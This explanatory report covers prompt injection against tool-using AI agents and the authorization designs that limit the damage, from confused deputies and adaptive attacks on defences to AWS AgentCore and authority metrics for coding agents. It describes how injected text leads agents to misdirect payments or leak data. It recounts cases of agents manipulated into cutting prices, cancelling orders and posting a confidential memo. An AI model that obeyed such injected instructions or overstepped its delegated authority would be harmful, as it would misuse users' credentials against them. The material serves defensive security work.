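# Authorization boundaries and session isolation in AI agents that read untrusted input

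## Why does reading untrusted text put an agent's authority at risk?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act for a user. A system's authority is the set of effects it is able and permitted to bring about. Agents have authority because they send messages, move money, change files and read private data. They also read emails, web pages and documents, and much of that text is untrusted content, meaning that someone with no right to instruct the agent may have written it. The model can mistake a sentence in that text for an instruction, and the agent may then use its user's permissions to do what a stranger wants.

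Authorization boundaries determine what an agent may do and on whose behalf. Session isolation keeps the text and state of one interaction out of another, for example one customer's conversation out of the next customer's. Computer security researchers have studied both since the time-sharing machines of the 1960s and 1970s, and their terms are still useful. But the older designs mostly assumed that a program can tell its instructions from its data, which a language model cannot reliably do.

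### An assistant that pays an invoice

Suppose the user of an assistant with a mailbox, a payment tool and web access makes one request, to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The assistant's model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness assembles what the model reads, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. The tools are functions the harness can execute, such as searching the mailbox, fetching a web page or making a payment. The harness, or a service behind it, also holds the credentials, which are the passwords or access tokens that the mail provider and the bank check before they act. The model's context is all the text it reads when it produces its next output.

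The request then runs like this:

1. The harness builds the context from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names the mailbox search and gives Bob's name as its argument.
3. The harness runs the search with the mailbox credential and adds the email, invoice included, to the context.
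4. The model reads the longer context and outputs a second call, which names the payment tool and gives an account number and an amount.
5. The harness sends the payment to the bank with the payment credential, and the money moves.

The account number and the amount come from the email, not the user, so the assistant cannot do its job if it ignores the email's contents. The user also does not control who wrote the email. Bob may have forwarded a supplier's invoice, someone may have taken over his account, or a stranger may have sent the message under his name.

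### One sequence of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for the next token from all the tokens so far, $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$. By step 4 of the example, the sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$ contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email. Nothing in the formula records who wrote which part. Harnesses insert markers between the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model's response to them is a learned tendency, with no mechanism to enforce the difference between the parts.

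Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, exploits this by placing instructions in content so that a model that reads them will follow them. The attacker is usually a third party who has no access to the agent and only needs to get it to read the text. In the example, the instructions might redirect the payment to another account or make the assistant forward other messages from the mailbox.

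In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that security engineers' frequent comparison of the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, which is much older, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers could fix it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values to the database engine separately, so the engine never interprets a value as a command. A language model offers no place to make that separation because, in his words, there is "only ever 'next token'". Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), who says that models process a single token sequence and that no reliable mechanism enforces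 privilege boundaries between the system prompt, the user's query and the content an agent retrieves.

The invoice example shows why this is hard to fix inside the model. The email has to influence the second tool call because it contains the amount, but it should not influence which tool the assistant calls or how many times. No part of the model enforces this distinction.

### The confused deputy and three older ideas

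Norm Hardy named the general pattern in 1988, in a short paper about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the system's billing records. A user asked the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it. The assistant becomes a confused deputy if a sentence in Bob's email determines where the user's money goes. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) therefore put prompt injection in the same class as confused-deputy attacks in their survey of web security, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*.

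Hardy's compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and those of the user who ran it, and it had no way to indicate which set it was using when it opened a file. Authority that applies to whatever a program does, without the program naming the permission it is using, is called ambient authority. The assistant has ambient authority if the harness attaches the payment credential to every payment call the model outputs, whatever text prompted the call. Fogel described a related failure in some agents with allow-lists, which name commands the agent may run without asking. In some attacks, these lists made the attacker's work easier because the commands the attacker used were already on them.

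Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described two of the standard remedies in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. Under least privilege, every program and every user has only the permissions the job requires. To pay one invoice, the assistant needs to read one message and make one payment. It doesn't need web access or permission to delete mail. Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. For the assistant, that means checking the account and amount each time it makes a payment, not only checking its authority when the user connects the bank.

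Least privilege alone does not prevent the theft in this example. An agent with only the permissions it needs to pay Bob can still pay a thief if the thief can choose the account number.

### Can training and filters stop a model from obeying?

This would matter less if models reliably ignored instructions in the content they read. Researchers have proposed many ways to make them do so, and the published test results have often looked excellent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examined why the results looked so good. Most of the tests were static, meaning that they ran a fixed list of known attacks and did not account for real attackers, who study a defence and change their attacks to beat it.

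The team tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Their automated attacks repeatedly generate candidate texts, try them on the defended system and use the scored results to produce better candidates. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other ten target prompt injection and work in four ways.

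Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defenses that work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the text to show the model what to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

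The defenses StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case tested and raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%.

Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that run alongside the model and flag suspicious text. Three of them let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and PIGuard, the best of the four, let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes, and a classifier strict enough to catch those would also flag a lot of legitimate mail.

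Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. The attack search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Data Sentinel, which plants a secret test task, failed in every case.

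These conditions favoured the attackers, who had large computing budgets and, against the classifiers, saw the detector's confidence score after each try. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant could not expect to see that score. The study also did not measure how much effort an attacker would need to break a defence. However, the human results somewhat weaken this objection. On a subset of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, with only limited information about the target. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a lightweight filter for unsophisticated attacks.

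They also note that training made image classifiers robust only when developers generated fresh attacks inside the training loop. OpenAI has since done this at scale. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, which OpenAI says it built partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that GPT-Red earns a reward for each valid failure it provokes. The defending models are rewarded for resisting attacks and completing the original task, so they can't do well by refusing everything. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, trained this way, fails six times less often than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections.

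GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine that the company Andon Labs runs with an AI agent. It got the agent to cut a price to the minimum, sell a new $100 item for that same minimum price and cancel another customer's order. The authorization boundary failed because the agent used its own authority to do things the customer had no authority to do. New safeguards were being tested after the disclosure.

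### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a developer's published report of its tests on a new model. In its cards, Anthropic breaks down injection results by setting, number of attempts and whether the product's additional safeguards are on. VentureBeat and Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, include excerpts. The benchmark in the last four rows of the table comes from the security firm Gray Swan.

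| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% over 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | – | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | 0.5% | – | VentureBeat |
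| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |

Training has plainly made models more resistant to prompt injection. Opus 5, released in July 2026, about two months after Opus 4.8, cut the attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark by more than half. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that no attacks on the model succeeded across 129 browser test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the newer model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card.

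These numbers also show that a single success rate is a poor measure of the risk, because the rate varies with the environment and the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, but in a graphical one it failed more often than not once the attacker had 200 tries. Repeated attempts also don't behave as if they were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred on an earlier Gray Swan test. If the attempts were independent, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The likely explanation is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so an average hides the vulnerable scenarios.

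OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. OpenAI itself measured the sixfold improvement from adversarial training, and it did so on direct injections. On the Gray Swan benchmark, which tests indirect injections, scores barely changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two figures come from Anthropic, a competitor that has reason to publish them because its own models lead on the benchmark. Robustness learned against one family of attacks may transfer poorly to another, as Nasr and colleagues would predict. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect. If the second score counts the attacks that failed, roughly one in 35 succeeded. These figures are second-hand, and a robustness score means little unless we know how strong the attacks were.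 VentureBeat found that the tests reported in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on a single surface.

Even the lowest attack success rates are a practical problem, because attackers can easily send many emails. An attack that works once in 500 attempts would succeed about 20 times if sent to 10,000 assistants.

### Attacks on working applications

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo use simulated tools. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten independently developed open-source applications, including a coding agent, an email assistant, a trading agent, an online shop, a smart home and a tool for operating server clusters. It defines 46 scenarios across these applications, each with a security policy, an attack objective, limits on what the attacker may touch, and a program that checks whether the violation happened. The program inspects the application's records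 after the attack, so an agent's statement that it has leaked a secret does not count as a leak.

GreyZone measures automated attack tools more than agents, and it has reported no success rates so far. It describes two runs, both using the attack tool Promptfoo. In the first, a collaborator on a software project tried to get an access key from the coding agent Letta Code, which ran on the model GLM-5.3-Flash. Ten messages produced no leak. In the second, an ordinary member of a company chat group wanted figures from a confidential memo. The group used the workplace application Clawith, which ran on the model GLM-4.7. The group's assistant refused at first, but by the fifth message it had accepted the member's unverified claim of approval, obtained the memo from a private agent that the member could not contact, and posted the figures to the group.

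The second run is a textbook example of a confused deputy. The application let one agent query the other without checking on whose behalf it was asking, and left the model to decide whether the member had permission. The two runs can't be used to compare the models, because the application, the secret and the number of messages all differed, and each was run only once. Both attackers also wrote to the agent directly, whereas an injection would be in content the agent reads. GreyZone includes a scenario close to Bob's invoice, in which text in an invoice's fields is meant to make a banking assistant pay the attacker, but Zhou and colleagues have not yet reported a result for it.

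### Injections on the public web

Google searched for prompt injections that people attempt outside the laboratory and published the results in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers looked for known injection phrases, had the Gemini model classify each match, and reviewed the remainder by hand. They needed this filtering because most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

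Most of the real injections were harmless or commercial. Site owners played pranks on AI readers, asked for a fairer summary, promoted their own business or tried to keep agents away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and apparently experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a small base whose size Google did not report.

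The method probably makes attackers look less capable than they are, because a search for well-known phrases misses attackers who use other wording. Google also excluded most social media. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint reported injections on live web pages in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a site's contributors, as well as its owner, can plant such text. None of this covers private mailboxes, which the invoice assistant reads and where an attacker can choose the victim. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cross mentions, let attackers steal data by injection without any action from the user.

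### Can anyone remove the problem?

David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. Detection, training and marking data are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises organisations to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Google's Workspace team has a similar view. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that the problem cannot be solved once and then left alone.

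The main evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's browser tests, with no failures in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, it would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% of scenarios, and it applies only to attacks like those tested. A bank would not accept a 2% failure rate in a payment system. It therefore seems right to design an agent on the assumption that its model may obey whatever it reads, and to treat good training as a way to make this rarer.

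Under that assumption, a designer has to estimate the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, which is how David C describes the impact of an injection. David C also argues that the most important protections are deterministic ones outside the model, which constrain what the system can do. For the invoice assistant, the worst case includes every message in the mailbox and every payment the bank would accept from the assistant, unless something other than the model sets a narrower limit.

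## Where does authority reside in an agent system?

If the model in the invoice assistant follows a thief's instructions, the money moves only because the harness holds a payment credential, the tool list includes a payment tool, the machine can connect to the bank, and no rule or person stops the call. A user can end the payments by revoking the credential, whatever the model outputs. Adding "never pay strangers" to the assistant's instructions is less reliable because the model may not follow them.

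A principal is a person, agent or service to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes five layers of principals: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoints, which are the mailboxes, databases and other services that carry out the calls. When an agent pays an invoice, the user who wants it paid, the program that holds the credential, the model that picks the action and the bank that receives the request can all be separate, so a valid credential gives the bank only weak evidence of what the user wanted.

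Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish permissions, grants and approvals. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and an approval is an explicit yes to a sensitive operation. The request to pay Bob's invoice is a grant. If the harness then shows the user an account number and an amount, and the user agrees, that is an approval. The tool list only determines what the model can call, which may be far more than the user meant to grant, so it is neither a grant nor an approval.

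### Seven places where authority sits

| Place | Who can change it | Can the model reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and tokens | The user or operator who obtained them, and the service that issued them | It can use them through any tool that attaches them, and can read them if they sit in files or variables open to the agent |
| Operating-system account | The machine's administrator | Yes, because the agent's commands run with the account's rights, unless a sandbox narrows them |
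| Logged-in browser sessions | The user, by logging out, or the website, by ending the session | Yes, through any browser tool that shares the user's logins |
| Tool list | The developer, the operator and often the user | It chooses from the list, and can extend it only if it can install tools or edit the configuration |
| Network access | The user or an administrator | It can use any open connection, but needs access to the settings to open more |
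| Permission settings | The user, the project's maintainers and the organization | Only if it can write to the settings files |
| People or models that approve | Whoever configures the harness | It cannot answer for them, but its request is part of what they read |

It matters whether the model can read credentials or only use them, because an attacker who obtains a copy can use it from another machine after the agent has stopped. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this threat as token theft and replay. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can access the files, credentials and network of its environment. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of the company's coding agent, Codex, therefore makes secrets available only during setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

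Another option is to leave the credential with an intermediary. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a research system that passes on the agent's requests without showing it a reusable credential. In SUDP, another research system, a custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved. Either intermediary keeps the credential from leaking, but whether it also stops a harmful request depends on what it checks.

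A coding agent on a laptop normally runs its commands under the account of the person who started it, so it can open any file that person can. Codex restricts this access with an operating-system sandbox that by default limits writing to the current workspace. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) explains that on Windows, the sandbox's preferred mode uses two dedicated accounts, which an administrator has to set up once.

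Browser sessions are easy to overlook as a source of authority because nobody gives the agent a credential. The browser already has a cookie from the user's last login, so websites treat the agent's actions in that browser as the user's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the access token names both the user and the agent. A website that cannot distinguish the agent from the user cannot give the agent narrower permissions or show afterwards which of them acted. If the invoice assistant controls a browser in which the user is logged in to the bank, it may still be able to make payments after its payment tool is removed.

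Tools often overlap, so restricting one can leave the same access open through another. Anthropic cautions that limiting the web-fetching tool in Claude Code, its coding agent, to approved sites does not limit network access if the agent can also run shell commands. Users can deny a whole tool, which removes it from the model's context, or deny certain commands, which blocks the matching calls but leaves the tool in place. OpenAI's Codex turns network access off by default for the commands it runs. An open connection also brings in untrusted content, so Codex's web search uses a stored index by default instead of live pages, though OpenAI still tells users to distrust the results.

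Claude Code, not the model, enforces its permission rules, so instructions in a prompt can't change them, but edits to its settings files can. Anthropic lists four of these files, besides those that an organization delivers centrally, and developers can share a project's rules by committing them with the code. Most edits, including changes to permissions, take effect in the running session, so an agent that could write to these files could widen its own authority during a task. Codex makes its configuration folder inside the workspace read-only for its agent. Claude Code applies separate rules to protected paths, and its deny rules apply in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. One mode skips the prompts for writing to protected paths, but Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

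When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the program can save the approval as a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The approver can also be a model. Codex can send requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user, which OpenAI describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same. In August 2026, Anthropic made model review the default on several plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Part of its reasoning, given in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

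### Whose permissions does the agent use?

Unlike the invoice assistant, an agent that serves a whole company has users with different permissions. The simplest arrangement is a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The account has access to everything any user might need, and the agent decides what to show each user.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) shows how this fails. An employee asks the agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If $R$ is the set of permitted pairs of principal and resource, then

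$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{HR}}) \notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{HR}}) \in R.$$

An agent that runs the query is a confused deputy, even though nobody has injected anything. The employee only had to ask.

Lending the agent an employee's login avoids this but creates other problems. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, part of its guidance for customers, lists both shared agent accounts and borrowed employee logins as mistakes. If several agents share an account, the logs do not show which of them acted. If an agent uses a person's login, the logs do not show whether the agent or the person acted, and the agent may reach resources meant only for people. AWS recommends that each agent have its own identity, with few permissions, and that each request also carry a signed statement identifying the user it serves. An agent that works with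 no user present has only its own identity. AWS also considers a service account suitable for data that belongs to the whole organization.

### AWS's AgentCore design

In 2026, AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* worked this out for a company in which the Sales and Finance departments use the same chat agent. When an employee asks for customer records in a database, the system does the following:

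1. The identity provider, which handles logins, issues the employee a signed token that states the department.
2. AgentCore, the service that runs the agent, checks the token before any of the agent's own code runs.
3. The agent's code sends a signed token to AWS's token service, which verifies it and returns temporary credentials tagged with the department. In the sample code they last 15 minutes.
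4. The access policy lets those credentials read only the records filed under that department.

AWS calls the agent "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper", and the agent's own account cannot read the database. If an injection makes a Sales employee's agent request Finance records, AWS refuses the request. The model cannot change the employee's department because the department comes from a signed token. AWS's policies do not govern Salesforce, so AgentCore exchanges proof of the user's identity for a Salesforce token, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules.

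The design is weaker for the company's document store, where AWS's policies cannot filter by department, so the agent's code has to add the filter to each search. The code takes the department from the user's token, not from the model, so an injection alone should not remove the filter, but a bug in the code could expose every department's documents. AWS acknowledges this risk and suggests separate stores where isolation matters more. The database limit is also only as specific as the information in the token, which here is a department, so every Sales employee's agent can read all the Sales records.

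In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, propose testing such designs against a simple rule that an agent should not be able to retrieve a record if the person it acts for cannot retrieve it through the normal application. This is a sensible upper limit on the agent's access, and it would have prevented the salary disclosure.

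An injected agent that runs with its user's permissions can do everything the user may do. *Delegation Without Trust* describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Suppose a sales director asks the agent to summarise a customer's email, and the email contains an injection. The director may read every contract in the department, so every check passes when the agent fetches them. If the agent can also send mail, it can send the contracts to the attacker, and the mail server will handle this as a message from an employee's agent.

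AWS writes that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". This is a fair claim about the boundary between Sales and Finance where AWS's policies or Salesforce enforce it, but no comparable boundary separates what the director is allowed to do from what the director asked for. The design doesn't help the invoice assistant, because its only user owns the bank account.

Surapani and colleagues explain the gap with two graphs. The delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, and the provenance graph records where each piece of content came from and where it may go. They argue that a system should consult both whenever an agent calls a tool. User-scoped credentials enforce the delegation graph, but nothing in AWS's example records that a stranger's email prompted the request for the contracts.

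### How AuthorityLens measures authority

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) start from results and ask which principals could bring each one about. An inventory of credentials, tools and settings does not show what these make possible in combination. They call each result an outcome, such as the deletion of a file outside the workspace, and define it by its target, its starting conditions and a test of whether it has happened. A declared list of outcomes is a portfolio, written $\mathcal{X}^*$.

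A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let its members achieve it without anyone else. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three banks and a single outcome, that a client's compensation reaches the client's account:

- In Bank A, the Case Handler has no access to payments. No coalition is sufficient.
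- In Bank B, the Case Handler can pay directly, so the only minimal coalition is $\{\text{Case Handler}\}$.
- In Bank C, the Case Handler can only request a payment and a Payment Reviewer can only approve one. The minimal coalition is $\{\text{Case Handler}, \text{Payment Reviewer}\}$.

In a real system, principals come and go as agents start other agents. For a configuration $C$, meaning a fixed set of settings and rules, Chen and colleagues therefore collect the minimal coalitions $\mathcal{M}_q(x)$ from every state $q$ that the configuration allows for outcome $x$:

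$$\mathcal{H}_C(x) = \bigcup_{q} \mathcal{M}_q(x).$$

System Authority is the fraction of the portfolio that the system can achieve at all. If $\mathcal{X}_C$ is the set of outcomes with at least one coalition, then

$$v_C = \frac{|\mathcal{X}_C|}{|\mathcal{X}^*|}.$$

Authority Separation is the number of principals that must take part, averaged over the achievable outcomes. For each outcome, the smallest coalition counts:

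$$\bar{m}_C = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_C|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_C} m_C(x), \qquad m_C(x) = \min_{S \in \mathcal{H}_C(x)} |S|.$$

Principal Authority measures how much one principal $p$ can do. Number the portfolio's outcomes from 1 to $n$. For outcome $i$, take the smallest coalition to which $p$ belongs and call its number of members $d_i$. The score is the average of the reciprocals,

$$a_C(p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{d_1} + \frac{1}{d_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_n}\right),$$

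where an outcome that $p$ cannot help to achieve adds zero. A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone and 1/2 for one that needs a partner. With the payment as the whole portfolio, the banks come out as follows:

| Bank | System Authority | Authority Separation | Case Handler | Payment Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | undefined | 0 | – |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

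Moving from A to B gives the bank a new power. The bank keeps that power in C, but a single person no longer controls it.

Principal Authority is based on a principal's best opportunity rather than its average one. If an agent can delete a file alone in some permitted state, it scores 1 for that outcome, even if it needs a reviewer in other states. Chen and colleagues argue that a more heavily reviewed route doesn't remove the power to act alone. A principal can also have a positive score without being necessary for the outcome. If Ann can make a payment alone and Ben and Carla can make it together, Ben and Carla each score 1/2, though Ann needs neither of them.

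### Results for three coding agents

Chen and colleagues measured which of 599 outcomes Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI could achieve across 13 configurations. The outcomes, a portfolio called Agent-599, include reading and changing files, managing accounts, deploying software and editing business records. The researchers examined the source code of specific versions and tested the operations in controlled environments. Where a step needed approval, they gave it, so an outcome counts as achievable if it would happen with the approver's consent.

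| Configuration | Achievable | By one principal | Needs two | Needs three | $v_C$ | $\bar{m}_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask; Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build; OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
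| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan, model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to what the system can achieve, changing a password and activating a group membership. The larger change is in who has to agree. In Ask mode, 279 outcomes need the agreement of both the user and the main agent, which Chen and colleagues call the Assistant. In Auto mode, they need the agreement of the Assistant and a reviewing model called Guardian. Under Full Access, the Assistant can achieve all 279 alone. An Assistant that has obeyed an injection can therefore achieve 599 outcomes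 without anyone else's consent under Full Access, compared with 318 in the other two modes.

OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but allows the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, and one principal suffices for each. The main agent and the agents it can delegate to all keep shell access. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, by contrast, removes the shell altogether, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

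These results also show that the length of a tool list is a poor guide to what an agent can reach. A shell is a single entry, but an agent can use it to reach databases, build systems and any online service where the user's software is already logged in. Chen and colleagues found that a few programmable interfaces like this account for a large part of the portfolio in all three products.

### Adding an agent and adding a reviewer

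A second agent can increase the number of principals that can act alone, or the number that must act together. If Bank B hires another Case Handler with the same access, either can pay alone, and both score 1. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. Bank C's reviewer illustrates authority separation, because the Case Handler can no longer pay without the reviewer and its score drops from 1 to 1/2.

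Subagents in these products mostly have the same authority as the agent that starts them. In Codex's Ask mode, the Assistant scores $(318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764$, and so does every eligible Assistant that it starts. OpenCode's Explore agent, which is meant for looking through code, scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. An injection that reaches Explore can therefore do as much as one that reaches the main agent. Gemini CLI gives its subagents less authority. Its Investigator, which has only tools for reading, scores 0.115, and its help agent scores zero.

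Gemini's model review divides authority among more parties. In Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user anything, the review lowers the Assistant's authority score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewing model 0.450. In Default mode, where the user has to confirm 473 outcomes, the reviewing model becomes a third necessary party alongside the user and the Assistant.

A reviewer can also hold its own authority. Codex's Guardian can run operations itself to investigate a request before deciding. Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes that it could achieve without the Assistant. Of these, 104 were reads, but 27 changed something, such as the state of a shell or terminal. Its score of 0.457 combines these powers with its part in the 279 reviewed outcomes. Guardian therefore needs its own limits, particularly if it reads the content that may have misled the Assistant.

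### Limits of the portfolio

All these figures depend on what Chen and colleagues put in the portfolio. Agent-599 has 146 outcomes that concern files and content and 62 that concern applications and business records, so it describes a software developer's machine better than an office assistant. Every outcome has the same weight, so the two that Full Access adds barely change System Authority, but a company might worry more about a changed password than a hundred ordinary file reads. The formulas also work with unequal weights, but someone would have to justify them.

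The portfolio also takes the credentials as given. If a test environment includes a client that is already logged in to a service, the login is treated as a starting condition and does not count as another principal. If a company never gave its agent such a login, fewer outcomes would be achievable in the same mode of the same product.

The measures count possible outcomes. They do not estimate how often a model would attempt one, how easily an injection could make it do so, or how much harm would result. Errors in the audit also tend to understate System Authority and overstate the required number of principals, because a route that Chen and colleagues missed could make another outcome achievable or a reviewer unnecessary. Individual scores could still be wrong in either direction.

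Authority Separation counts every reviewer as a full second principal, even one who is careless or easily misled. Chen and colleagues note, citing Anthropic, that people accept most permission prompts. Codex's Ask mode would score 1.467 whether the user reads each request or always clicks yes.

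## What decides whether a particular tool call is allowed?

Suppose someone has replaced the account number on Bob's invoice with a thief's. The assistant's model reads the email and outputs a payment call with the right amount and the thief's account number. The harness can apply three kinds of check before the payment is made, but only per-call authorization can distinguish this call from a legitimate one.

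Capability gating limits in advance which tools the harness offers an agent. If the user wants the assistant to pay invoices, the tool list includes the payment tool, so a call that pays a thief passes. An argument-format check compares the call with the tool's schema, which describes the arguments the tool accepts. The schema might require an account number in a standard format and a positive amount. The thief has a real bank account, so the call passes this check too. Per-call authorization determines whether each call may run, given its actual arguments. To refuse the payment to the thief, the harness needs information that isn't in the tool list or the schema, such as which accounts the user has agreed to pay.

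### What common frameworks check by default

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), Mellafe Zuvic examined whether three toolkits for building agents authorize each call. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to Stripe's payment service. He read the public source code at fixed versions and traced a call from the model's output to the tool. All three toolkits have capability gating, but none by default checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses calls that violate it.

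LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks the input's structure, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value does not stop it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has an allowlist of actions, and its API key can be restricted to certain operations. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, the customer and the other details as the model wrote them.

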